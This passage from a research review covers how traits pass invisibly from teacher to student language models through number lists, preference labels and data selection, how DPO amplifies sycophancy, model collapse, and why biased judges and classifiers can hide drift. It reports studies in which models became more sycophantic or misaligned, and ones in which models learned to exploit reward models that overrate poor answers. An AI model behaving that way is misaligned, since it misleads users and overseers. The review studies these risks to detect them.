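The students acquired only a small part of the lean, with gaps 2 to 9% as large as the teachers' on the covered questions. But the average gap was positive for every student model, task, type of opinion and method of training the teacher.

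The larger gaps are probably not due to chance. Repeating the training changed the opinion-trained models' agreement scores by a few points. If each student's score varies by about 4 points, the difference between two students' scores varies by about 5.7. Each student model appears in 45 pairs, so its average gap should vary by roughly $5.7/\sqrt{45} \approx 0.8$ points. The gaps for Llama and OLMo are well above that, but the gaps for Qwen are not. This estimate is rough because many pairs share a teacher.

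A more serious worry is that the students learned to prefer certain option numbers rather than learning an opinion. The teachers had answered the survey questions by number, which affected their answers to WinoGrande, where the options are also numbered. Some teachers chose option 1 for 13% of its questions and others for 95%, although it was correct for 51%. For religion, one group's answers tended to have higher numbers than the other's, so a student that had only learned to prefer higher numbers could seem to have acquired a religious outlook. However, the transfer also occurred with MMLU, where the options have letters and the teachers chose each letter about equally often, and with the written mathematics solutions.

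The teachers were also poor at the tasks. They averaged 54.2% accuracy on WinoGrande, where guessing would get 50%, and training on their mathematics solutions cut the Qwen student's accuracy from 68.9% to 29.6%. A developer would normally choose better teachers, which would give the same correct answers more often. A teacher's lean might then affect the data less, at least when the student sees only the final answer.

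None of the students shared the teachers' base model, so the usual account of subliminal learning does not easily explain the result. Liu and colleagues showed that the leanings transferred but did not identify what in the answers carried them.

### Traits carried by labels

A judge model can influence a student model without writing any of its training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), an unbiased model wrote lists of numbers, and a copy of it that preferred a particular animal acted as the judge, deciding which lists were labeled chosen or rejected. Training on these labels moved the student's preference toward the judge's animal, and swapping the labels moved it away. The effect was clearer for cats and lions than for pandas.

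In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) detected similar transfer in 17 of 48 settings when a judge scored a student's own attempts in GRPO. The shifts were small, typically about 7% in the relative probability of two animals' names, and in several settings the student's actual answers stayed the same. With judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of the unwanted disposition reached the student's answers. They detected no transfer when the judge came from a different model family. In the negotiation experiment by Anantaprayoon and colleagues, an OpenAI model scored a Qwen model, so this kind of transfer seems less likely there than in a system where a model judges its own copies.

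The most realistic case involves preference pairs from OLMo 3's published training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying et al., 2026) measured how often a model gives a correct answer and then abandons it when the user objects. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after DPO. Yet only 11 of roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in wrongly. A judge model also found slightly less agreement with users in the chosen answers (5.9%) than in the rejected ones (6.4%).

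The difference came from which models had written the answers. In about half of the pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen answer, and a small Qwen model that gave in to users far less often wrote the rejected one. A student trained on these pairs alone gave in 35% of the time, and swapping their labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. Across 15 other pairings of models, the student gave in more often when the model that wrote the chosen answers gave in much more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones. But larger models generally gave in more, so the students may have been learning to resemble larger models in many ways.

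This is evidence that a model's behaviour can change without a matching difference between the chosen and rejected answers, and it is clearer evidence than Bhatia and colleagues' UltraFeedback results.

Even the choice of which real examples to keep can pass a trait to a model. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, used subsets of 25,000 pairs selected from a collection of 740,000. Compared with random subsets of the same size, one selected subset made models more sycophantic and another made them more misaligned. The effects also appeared in models unrelated to the one that guided the selection.

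### Is the effect limited to LoRA?

Much of this evidence comes from *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap alternative to adjusting all of a model's weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are thin, $\alpha$ scales the addition, and the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the addition can have. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 trains about 65,500.

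Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of this method. In their experiments, cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. A student therefore does not always inherit its teacher's traits, and a test under a different system prompt could miss a trait that appears in use.

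Their broader claim, that transfer requires LoRA, has not held up. Morgulis and Hewitt biased the teacher by altering its activations directly, and its traits then transferred under full fine-tuning. The traits also transferred to Llama and Phi models, where prompting the teacher had little effect. However, altering activations is a stronger intervention than instructing the teacher to love cats.

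Hu and colleagues kept the prompted teacher and changed how the student learned. They first showed that a method called SALVE could recover the teacher's trait from the data even when the student had not acquired it. They then added 16 random tokens (words or word fragments) or emojis to the student's system prompt during both training and testing. In another version, they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that turns each token into numbers, without LoRA. Both changes strengthened subliminal learning and produced it in Llama models that had shown almost none. A student's unchanged behaviour therefore does not prove that the data is clean, because the same data may affect a student trained differently. These results do not show what happens under full fine-tuning, because training only the embeddings, like using LoRA, leaves most of the model fixed.

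Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After full fine-tuning on 25,800 lists, the student named the cat only 3% of the time, much as Nief and colleagues would expect. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning transferred the preference strongly too. Repeating a set of 10,000 lists 40 times did not have the same effect at high ranks, so the variety of examples mattered more than the amount of training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found a trace of the effect under full fine-tuning, where students trained on number lists generated pictures of cats more often.

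The likely explanation, which Feng and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that limits on training favour simple solutions. A student with many free weights and few examples can memorise the lists, while a more restricted one does better by adopting the preference behind them. If so, a larger $\beta$ in DPO could strengthen a hidden trait, though developers might expect it to protect the model by holding it close to its starting point. On selected preference pairs, raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 did strengthen the trait, and at 0.02 the students barely acquired it.

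The dispute matters for the political results because Liu and colleagues trained their student models with LoRA. The gaps they found might be smaller under full fine-tuning with the same 5,000 answers, and larger with more data.

### What filtering can leave behind

Filtering works when a few examples cause the problem. Blank, Ying and colleagues deleted as many as 60,000 preference pairs from the OLMo data without reducing the model's tendency to give in to users. In earlier work, the same method had removed 63% of a different unwanted behaviour by deleting 30,000 pairs. They estimate that a developer could discard over 70% of the OLMo dataset without affecting the tendency to give in, because each pair contributes only a little to it.

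*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that students often acquired the teacher's trait even after the researchers paraphrased the prompts in the data. The researchers left the teacher's answers unchanged, so rewriting those might work better.

A developer who removes openly biased passages from deliberation data may therefore leave some influence behind. Debates with personas deserve the most suspicion, because a persona is much like the instruction to love cats. Suppose a developer gives one copy of a model a nationalist persona, has it debate school mathematics, and trains another copy, without the persona, on its solutions. This closely resembles the number-sequence experiment, with a political outlook in place of a preference for an animal. Two opposing personas might cancel each other out, but only if they supply similar amounts of the student's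 training text.

Copies without personas pose less of this risk because the teacher and student begin with the same values, so the text is unlikely to carry new ones. The choice of winners could still introduce them. If a judge with political preferences picks the better of two mathematics arguments, the labels might carry some of those preferences even though neither argument mentions politics.

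No published experiment appears to have tested any of this on debates, critiques or negotiated compromises. A first test could train a student on the mathematics debates just described and measure its views on immigration, using debates between copies with neutral personas as the matched control. Repeating the test with a student from another model family would help to show how the views were passed on. If the shift disappeared, it probably depended on patterns specific to the shared model. If it remained, the debates probably contained faint traces that other models could learn from, and a closer reading might find them.

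## What happens when the trained model writes the next dataset

Each time a trained model writes the data for the next round, small errors can grow. The model can lose its rare views, or it can move a little further toward one side in every round. These problems have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

### How rare views disappear

*Model collapse* is the loss of quality and variety in models that learn repeatedly from the output of earlier models. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) traces it to three kinds of error that build up with each round of training. A finite dataset misses some of what the earlier model could have written, the new model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best fit.

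The finite dataset alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose 1% of a model's answers on immigration propose choosing immigrants by lottery. A dataset of 100 answers has a $0.99^{100}$, or 37%, chance of containing none of them. If the next model only reproduces what is in the dataset, the lottery proposal is permanently lost. Common views can disappear in the same way, though it takes longer. According to Xie and Hu, without any human data, a language model's output eventually concentrates on a single outcome, and each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

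Collapse therefore need not favour one side. If 60% of a model's answers support open gates and a developer runs the whole loop many times, about 60% of the loops will end with a model whose answers always support open gates and 40% with one whose answers never do. Every loop loses variety, but the average over all the loops is still 60%, so this is not directional drift.

The way a developer samples a model's answers can bias the next dataset in one direction. In *Data Feedback Loops*, an early study of this problem, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) imagine photos of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always gives the most likely label calls every one of them a nurse, while a model that labels a random two thirds of them as nurses keeps the original balance.

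A low temperature moves a language model toward always giving the most likely answer. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified model in which a temperature of $T$ raises each outcome's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.7, a view that starts with 55% of the answers gets 57% of the next dataset and 77% after five rounds, if every new model copies its dataset exactly. Real temperature settings act on words rather than whole views, so the size of the effect is hard to predict.

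Counting the answers on each side can miss some of the loss. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) repeatedly trained an image model on pictures of clothing and accessories. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. A language model could likewise oppose immigration as often as before while losing the best-known arguments against it.

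### Replacing old data or adding to it

Early results on collapse were pessimistic. According to the survey in *Context Collapse* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues found that indiscriminate training on model output made rare events vanish, and called the damage irreversible. Theorists later concluded that even 0.1% synthetic data could stop a model from improving as its dataset grows.

Much of the early work assumed that each round's output replaces all the earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) disputes that assumption. In linear models, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if new data replaces old, but it stays below a fairly small constant if the developer keeps the original data and adds each round's output to it. One reason is that each new batch makes up a smaller share of the growing dataset, so its errors have less effect.

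More recent work has narrowed the disagreement. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves, for a simple statistical model, that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement, however large each dataset is. Keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites theoretical work in which keeping the old data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

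Marchi and colleagues calculated how much human data would guarantee stability, and concluded that an earlier estimate was too low because it relied on ordinary geometric distance. Two distributions over 10,000 possible outcomes, each spread evenly over a different half, have no outcome in common, yet the ordinary distance between them is only 0.02. A training loop could therefore count as stable under the earlier estimate after losing most of what people write.

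Marchi and colleagues use a different measure, on which these two distributions are as far apart as possible. To keep the error small on this measure, the ratio of human to synthetic data has to grow much faster than the number of possible outcomes. That would be impractical for a language model, which has an enormous number of them. However, the calculation gives enough human data to guarantee stability, and a loop with less may also be stable.

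### A slight preference, repeated

Selection moves a model in a consistent direction more dependably than chance does. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop in which someone picks a preferred output from several and the next model learns only from the picks. It proves that the average reward keeps rising until it reaches the highest level that the original model could produce. The reward is whatever the selector prefers, so it could be accuracy, politeness or a political view.

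A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose every answer on immigration takes either view A or view B, and $p$ is the share that takes view A. A judge compares two random answers and, when they differ, picks view A 55% of the time. Both answers take view A with probability $p^2$, and they differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. The share of view A in the next dataset is therefore

$$p' = p^2 + 0.55 \times 2p(1-p) = p + 0.1\,p(1-p)$$

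View A's share of the answers rises from 50% to 52.5% after one round and to about 73% after ten. The gain per round is largest when the views are evenly split, because the judge's preference matters only when the two answers differ.

Fresh human data limits the shift. If a share $h$ of every new dataset is human writing that favours neither view, the equation becomes

$$p' = \frac{h}{2} + (1-h)\,\big[\,p + 0.1\,p(1-p)\,\big]$$

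| Human share of each new dataset | View A after ten rounds | Where view A settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 100% |
| 5% | 68% | 80% |
| 20% | 59% | 60% |
| 50% | 52% | 52% |

These figures assume that every model reproduces its dataset exactly, that the datasets are large enough for chance not to matter, and that the judge's preference never changes. They also assume that the human data is balanced. If human writing made up a fifth of each dataset and 70% of it took view A, view A's share would settle near 77%.

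Human data stops the drift in this example but does not cancel the judge's preference. Ferbach and colleagues proved a similar general result. With real data in every round, the model stays within a limited distance of the human distribution, but its average reward remains higher than the human data's.

Keeping all the earlier data prevents collapse in linear models, but it would only slow this kind of drift, not end it. Suppose the original dataset is balanced and every round adds an equally large batch of the judge's picks. View A then reaches only 55% after ten rounds, but its share never stops rising.

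The shift also depends on how many answers the judge can choose from. With a very large number of candidates, each round multiplies the odds of view A by 55/45, and view A reaches 88% after ten rounds instead of 73%. Ferbach and colleagues showed that $t$ rounds of this kind give the same result as one round of reinforcement learning from human feedback with $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of mild selection are therefore equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.1$, where the formula for preference training predicts very large shifts.

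### When the judge changes with the model

The judge in the example stays the same throughout, but in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), each model generates and judges the preference pairs that train its successor, so the judge changes whenever the model does.

People's preferences may also change as they read what models write. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe this mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. In each round, users pick their favourites from a generative model's outputs. The next model learns from these picks, sometimes mixed with fixed reference data, and the users' preferences then move part of the way toward its average output.

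Without reference data, the final result depends on the starting point. An output that starts with a large enough advantage, both in the model and in users' preferences, eventually crowds out the others. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same equilibrium from every starting point. Wei and colleagues' proof requires more than five sixths of each dataset to be reference data, and a still larger share when users choose more decisively. They acknowledge that this strict condition rests on worst-case estimates.

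Experiments tested the theory with simulated users and an image model that could draw ten kinds of object. When the users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When they preferred cats, cats became dominant instead. With 90% reference data, the ten kinds stayed roughly equally common in both cases. The users' preferences moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, so these runs mostly show the effect of a strong, nearly constant preference.

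The make-up of the reference data mattered as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted four of the ten kinds of object to each keep at least 8% of the output. Evenly spread reference data failed to achieve this even when it made up half of each dataset, while a mix designed to protect those four kinds succeeded when it made up only a third. Similarly, a developer who knew which views on immigration were disappearing from a loop's output could add more human writing that expressed them, although choosing which views to protect is a value judgment.

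A debate decided by majority vote is an extreme case of a changing judge, because the winner depends on the model's current lean. If three copies answer independently and each chooses view A with probability $p$, view A wins with probability $p^2(3-2p)$. Suppose each new model learns only from the winning answers, with the other assumptions as before. A model that starts at 55% for view A reaches 83% after five rounds and 98% after seven. One that starts at 45% moves just as quickly toward view B.

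Human data is less effective in this loop. With 20% balanced human data, the model still ends near 85% or 15%, depending on which view starts ahead. The model returns to 50% from every starting point only when the human share exceeds one third. Chance could therefore send repeated runs to opposite sides on topics where a model is almost evenly split. A judge with a fixed preference would instead push all the runs the same way.

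*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies training in which developers keep updating the reward model on answers from the latest version of the language model. The language model learns to write poor answers that the reward model overrates, and the feedback on those answers reinforces the mistake. Standard training ignores the language model's influence on the next reward model. Adding a term to account for that influence prevented the problem in controlled simulations and in a small Llama model.

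### Models that learn from one another

Many developers also train on text from other companies' models, so a loop can run through several organisations. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network with arrows from each data source to the models that learn from it. A model escapes collapse only if every model it learns from, directly or indirectly, has data that traces back to a stable source.

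One stable source is not enough to prevent collapse. In one of the paper's examples, a model learns both from a stable source and from another model that trains only on its own output. The second model's errors keep growing and spread to the first, which collapses too. The stable source can be human data or a model that never changes. A frozen model would steady the network, but if it leaned to one side on immigration, it would also pass on that lean in every round.

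*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) adds human selection to a system of two models. Each model learns from a mix of real data, unselected model output and output that people have picked. The paper proves that the system settles at a single stable point if the share of real data is large enough for both models. Neural networks generally violate the proof's mathematical assumptions, but the experiments suggest that the findings still apply when those assumptions fail.

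When a model is trained in isolation, more human selection of its outputs always brings it closer to its users' preferences. Zhang and colleagues found that this is no longer true when two models exchange data. Selecting one model's outputs changes what the other learns, and the other's outputs then become training data for the first. Depending on how the second model responds, the extra selection can help the first model less than expected or even make it less aligned with its own users. A developer who tests one model's training loop in isolation would miss this effect.

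### Gender bias over five rounds

The most detailed experiment on bias in repeated language-model training concerns gender and occupations, not politics. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. Then, for five rounds, they had the model write new biographies and trained on those.

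The researchers generated the biographies in two ways. In the *seeded* version, the model continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography. In the *few-shot* version, it wrote a new biography based on three human-written examples. They also compared two starting points for each round. A *continued* model built on its training from previous rounds, while a *restarted* model went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained only on the newest data.

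To measure bias, they asked the model to choose between a person's real profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. For each profession $c$, the gap is the difference in accuracy between men's and women's biographies:

$$\text{gap}_c = \text{accuracy}_c(\text{men}) - \text{accuracy}_c(\text{women})$$

The table shows the typical size of this gap across the 28 professions, in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap. The typical gap was 13.2 points after the initial training on human biographies.

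| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded, continued | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Few-shot, continued | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Seeded, restarted | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Few-shot, restarted | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
| Human biographies only | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | not reported |

The last row is a control. More training on human biographies did not increase the gap, but the gap for every model trained on synthetic biographies stayed above its starting level. This is good evidence that the synthetic text increased the bias.

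The evidence that the bias compounds is weaker. Much of the increase came in the first round, and later figures moved up and down by several points. The results also don't show how much repeated runs would differ. In the continued few-shot version, the gap fell almost back to where it began. By then the model scored 24.6% on a general-knowledge test, about the same as guessing, and its accuracy on professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap may therefore have shrunk because the model lost ability rather than because it became fairer.

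Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines. The first seeded round supports this, since the gap rose by 2.7 points while the general-knowledge score barely changed. But the later decline in ability also occurred in the model that had seen only human biographies, which scored 34.6% on general knowledge after four rounds, compared with 33.8% for the continued seeded model.

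Squaring the gaps removes their sign, so the figures for single professions show direction better. In the continued seeded version, the gap in favour of male attorneys grew from 20.5 to 49.0 points, and the gap in favour of female nurses grew from 8.8 to 42.8. For fashion models, however, the gap switched from favouring men to favouring women and back again. The loop seems to have strengthened some stereotypes and added a good deal of scatter.

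Taori and Hashimoto give a limit on how far such feedback can go. Suppose people add $m$ new examples in each round and the latest model labels another $k$, while all the old data stays in the set. If training adds at most $\delta$ to the bias already in its data, the total increase can never exceed

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

With 20% human data, the total increase is at most five times the increase from a single training run. In experiments, gender bias grew considerably in a system that labelled photographs. Toxicity and repetition grew in a language model, but much less when it sampled its text at random than when it searched for the most probable text. A developer can therefore reduce feedback by adding human data or by making the model's output match the variety of its training data more closely.

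### Continued pretraining and repeated preference training

Much of the text that models write ends up on the web, where developers collect it to pretrain new models. A pretrained model that copied its data exactly would have the same lean as its predecessor. Repeated preference training differs because the same preference can push the model again in every round.

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) compared the two more directly in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave Qwen and Llama models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, contempt for humanity and superstitious optimism, and then repeatedly trained models on their predecessors' output. They counted a trait as amplified if its score rose by at least 15 points out of 100 in the fourth cycle or later.

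To imitate pretraining, the researchers trained models on free-form documents that earlier models had written. The trait was amplified in only 12 of 270 trials. With SFT on ordinary answers, traits also usually persisted or faded. The few cases of amplification were fragile. In one, superstitious optimism was amplified when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but it faded when there were 26. It was not amplified in any of ten repeats of the same experiment with new random seeds.

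By contrast, DPO amplified traits over a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme, while the answers stayed fairly coherent. In each cycle, the researchers marked the latest model's answers as chosen and the original model's as rejected, then trained the latest model further on these pairs. When they restarted each cycle from the original model instead, the amplification almost entirely disappeared.

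The reason probably lies in the reference model. As *TPMM-DPO* (2026) explains, developers who repeat DPO usually take the model from the previous round as the new reference:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}^{(t+1)} = \pi_t$$

If each round uses the previous round's model as the reference, the penalty for moving away from the reference holds the model near its latest position rather than its original one. If the data always favours support for immigration by 60 to 40 and $\beta = 1$, the formula for preference training multiplies the odds of support by 1.5 in every round. A model that starts at 50% support moves to 60%, 69%, 77%, 84% and 88% over five rounds. If every round instead starts from the original model and uses it as the reference, support is 60% after each round.

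Roe and colleagues show that repeated DPO can amplify a trait when the preference always favours it, but they built that preference into the data. A real judge might be inconsistent, or might stop favouring a trait once it became extreme. The datasets were also small, and the researchers measured each trait with only 12 questions, so the results may not carry over to full-scale pretraining.

Continued pretraining can still cause directional drift. Gender bias grew in the biographies experiment although nobody selected the synthetic text. Earlier work that Roe and colleagues cite found that political bias grew in GPT-2, a much older model, when it trained repeatedly on its own political documents. People also choose which model outputs to publish, share and recommend. If they consistently prefer one side's answers on immigration, the text that reaches the web has already been selected, and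 pretraining on it becomes more like the loop Ferbach and colleagues studied.

The choice of method therefore matters more when a developer trains on deliberation data repeatedly. Training each new model from the same original checkpoint on revised answers resembles the imitation loops in which traits mostly persisted or faded. Continuing to train one model on the winners of its own debates is more like the DPO loop in which traits grew, especially if the same side keeps winning.

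## Measuring drift and finding its cause

An unintended shift in a model's values could come from the deliberation, the judge, the training method or the model that wrote the text. To tell these causes apart, a developer has to change one at a time. No published experiment appears to have done this with debates, critiques and compromises and then tested the trained models' wider values. However, most of the methods needed can be found in existing studies.

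### One source model, five sets of answers

The experiment would use one source model and one list of prompts that mixes contested questions with ordinary tasks such as mathematics and cooking. The model would first answer every prompt in a single attempt, and these single-author answers would be the matched control. It would then answer the same prompts through debate, through critique and revision, and through negotiation. For a fifth set, it would reconsider its own answers as many times as the debaters did, but without reading anyone else's, as in the control by Batra and colleagues.

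The developer would train a copy of one starting model on each set, with the same settings and several random seeds. The sets should have the same number of words as well as the same number of examples, because a debate transcript is much longer than a single answer. The fairest first comparison would use only the final answers, trimmed to similar lengths. A later comparison could add the transcripts.

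The starting model should already be able to answer questions. Before any post-training, the models in Liu and colleagues' experiment mostly picked whichever option came first, so almost any training would have looked like a change of opinion.

Testing at every checkpoint shows when a shift happens. Bhatia and colleagues tested their models every 100 or 500 steps and calculated the *drift time*:

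$$\eta = \frac{\text{steps until the stance comes close to its peak or low point}}{\text{total steps}}$$

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of the extreme value. The drift time was 0.09 for the rise in neutrality on immigration under WildChat and 0.42 for the rise in support for climate action under SimPO. A developer who tested only the final model could miss a shift that later training reversed. Regular tests also show whether a shift began when the model started to lose general ability. If it did, the shift would be harder to interpret as a change in values.

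### Swapping the labels and the judge

Preference training needs further arms, because the cause could be either the answers or the labels. The developer can train one copy on the debate's preference pairs and another on the same pairs with chosen and rejected swapped. Let $D$ be the shift with the original labels and $D'$ the shift with the swapped ones. If the two effects simply add up, then

$$\text{effect of the labels} = \frac{D - D'}{2} \qquad \text{effect of everything else} = \frac{D + D'}{2}$$

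For example, in the sycophancy experiment by Blank, Ying and colleagues, the rate of giving in to users went from 12% before training to 35% after training with the original labels, or 0.6% after training with the swapped ones. These shifts are about +23 and −11 points, so the labels account for roughly 17 points and everything else for 6. The split is approximate because a rate of 12% can't fall by more than 12 points.

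If a model trained on immigration debates moved toward support with either set of labels, the developer should look for the cause in the prompts, the text or the training method rather than in who won. Blank, Ying and colleagues tested the effect of the training method. SFT on the chosen answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, while six other preference methods produced at least as much as DPO, so most of the effect depended on the contrast between the two answers.

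For the arm with a different judge, the developer keeps the answer pairs and has another model choose between them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) has a suitable design. It trains two versions of Gemma 4 12B with DPO on the same answer pairs, one with labels derived from written rules and the other with labels from a judge model. It repeats the training five times per version and compares runs from the two versions that share a seed. The paper notes that the variation between seeds reflects only the randomness of training, and not the uncertainty from the choice of dataset and test questions or from applying the result to other models.

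Two judges that agree on nearly every pair will produce nearly identical models. A more informative test would train on the pairs where they disagree, after checking whether those disagreements favour one side.

### How many answers, how many runs

Suppose a model supports immigration in 50% of its answers after training on single-author data, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 55% after training on debates. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the *power* of the test) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of independent answers needed from each arm is

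$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,\big]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power.

Answers to the same question are correlated, because some questions draw supportive answers from almost any model. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of answers is multiplied by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. At five answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the test needs about 4,680 answers, five to each of 936 questions. Bhatia and colleagues had 50 questions on each topic. With five answers to each, they could detect a shift of about 12 points on one topic if all 250 answers were independent, and about 22 points if the correlation were 0.5.

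Asking both models the same questions recovers much of the loss, because the developer can compare them question by question. If the two models' rates of support are correlated at 0.8 across questions, about 315 questions with five answers each are enough.

Collecting more answers does not reduce the variation between training runs. If results from repeated runs of the same training have a standard deviation of $s$, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes roughly $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 s^2 / 0.05^2$ runs per arm.

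| Spread between runs | Runs per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1 |
| 0.03 | 6 |
| 0.05 | 16 |
| 0.076 | 37 |

The first and last rows use the extremes that Liu and colleagues found for their agreement score, which is a different measure, so these rows are only a guide. The developer always needs several runs to estimate the spread between them. Even if thousands of answers show that two particular models differ, debate may not have caused the difference.

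Directional drift also has to recur across runs. If training had no effect, six runs would all move the same way by chance once in 32 experiments, and five runs would do so once in 16.

Testing many topics raises the risk of false alarms. Comparing three kinds of deliberation data with the control on 11 topics takes 33 tests, and if the tests are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will cross the 5% threshold by luck. Dividing the threshold by 33 fixes this but raises the number of independent answers needed from 1,560 to about 3,200. A solution that needs fewer answers is to choose one main comparison before training and treat the rest as hypotheses for a second experiment.

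### Four ways to test a model's values

Open questions produce answers closest to what users see. Bhatia and colleagues took theirs from PRISM, a collection of prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots, and reworded prompts that were statements as questions. Their classifier's neutral category combines refusals with balanced discussion, so a model that stops answering questions about immigration would get a similar score to one that learns to present both sides. The classifier should label refusals separately.

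Survey questions don't require a classifier, and the developer can compare the answers with those of real people. But the results depend on how the questions are asked. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested models on the World Values Survey in three languages. Their measured similarity to people in five countries changed significantly depending on whether they reasoned first and whether they gave their most likely answer or a random sample. Two common measures of similarity also correlated only weakly with each other. A developer should fix the format in advance and shuffle the options. The survey should also include both questions that the training data covered and new ones, because Liu and colleagues found amplification on the covered questions and the opposite on the new ones.

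Moral dilemmas let a developer vary one feature at a time, such as whether the most beneficial act also breaks a rule. They would be the natural test for the utilitarian shift that Keshmirian and colleagues saw in groups of models.

Behavioural tests measure what a model chooses when nobody asks for its opinion, which can differ a good deal from its stated values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models' answers to a values questionnaire with their choices in everyday scenarios and found a correlation of only 0.3, slightly below the 0.4 for people. The questionnaire therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in the models' choices. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites several other studies that found similar gaps. A developer could adapt the betting test by Betley and colleagues so that a high estimate sends money to a group that supports immigration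 and a low estimate sends it to a group that opposes immigration.

When the tests disagree, the pattern can help identify the cause. If a model's open-ended answers become more neutral while its forced choices on surveys move toward support, it has probably developed a stronger lean and learned to avoid the subject. If only the survey answers move, the model may have come to prefer certain option numbers. Movement on all four tests would be much stronger evidence of value drift than a large shift on one.

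Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily their answers change. Liu and colleagues tried to change their Llama models' answers in several ways, including one they call "override". Among models that leaned Republican after two training stages, override flipped 10% of answers if the model had been neutral after the first stage, and 2% if it had leaned Republican all along.

### When the classifier shares the teacher's bias

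A classifier's mistakes can hide drift even when they are random. The hand check by Bhatia and colleagues, in which two of them agreed with 92% of GPT-4o's labels, covered 100 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 96%. Suppose the classifier misses 8% of supportive answers and wrongly labels 8% of the others as supportive. A true shift of 5 points then looks like

$$(1 - 0.08 - 0.08) \times 5 = 4.2 \text{ points}$$

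and the number of independent answers needed per arm rises from 1,560 to about 2,200.

A bias shared by the teacher and the classifier can hide much more of the drift. Suppose the teacher often writes that immigration has well-documented benefits "although some people have concerns", and a classifier with similar training usually labels such answers neutral. If training changes 20% of a student's answers from balanced to slanted in this way, and the classifier labels three quarters of those neutral, the measured shift is 5 percentage points instead of 20.

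The matched control removes some of this error, because the same teacher wrote its data. But if debate produces more of these answers than single-author writing does, the classifier will understate the difference the developer wants to measure.

The 92% agreement doesn't show whether GPT-4o's mistakes favour one side, because eight disagreements are too few to tell. The researchers also seem to have checked GPT-4o's labels instead of labelling the answers independently, which tends to raise agreement. They used GPT-4o to classify both the training data and the trained models, so if it missed the same lean in both, the data and the models would still appear to match.

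*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) gives some evidence of how large such a bias is for matters of style. It used a Gemini model to compare the personality traits of Gemini, Claude and GPT models, and found some bias related to model family, but too little to change its main results. A political bias could be larger or smaller.

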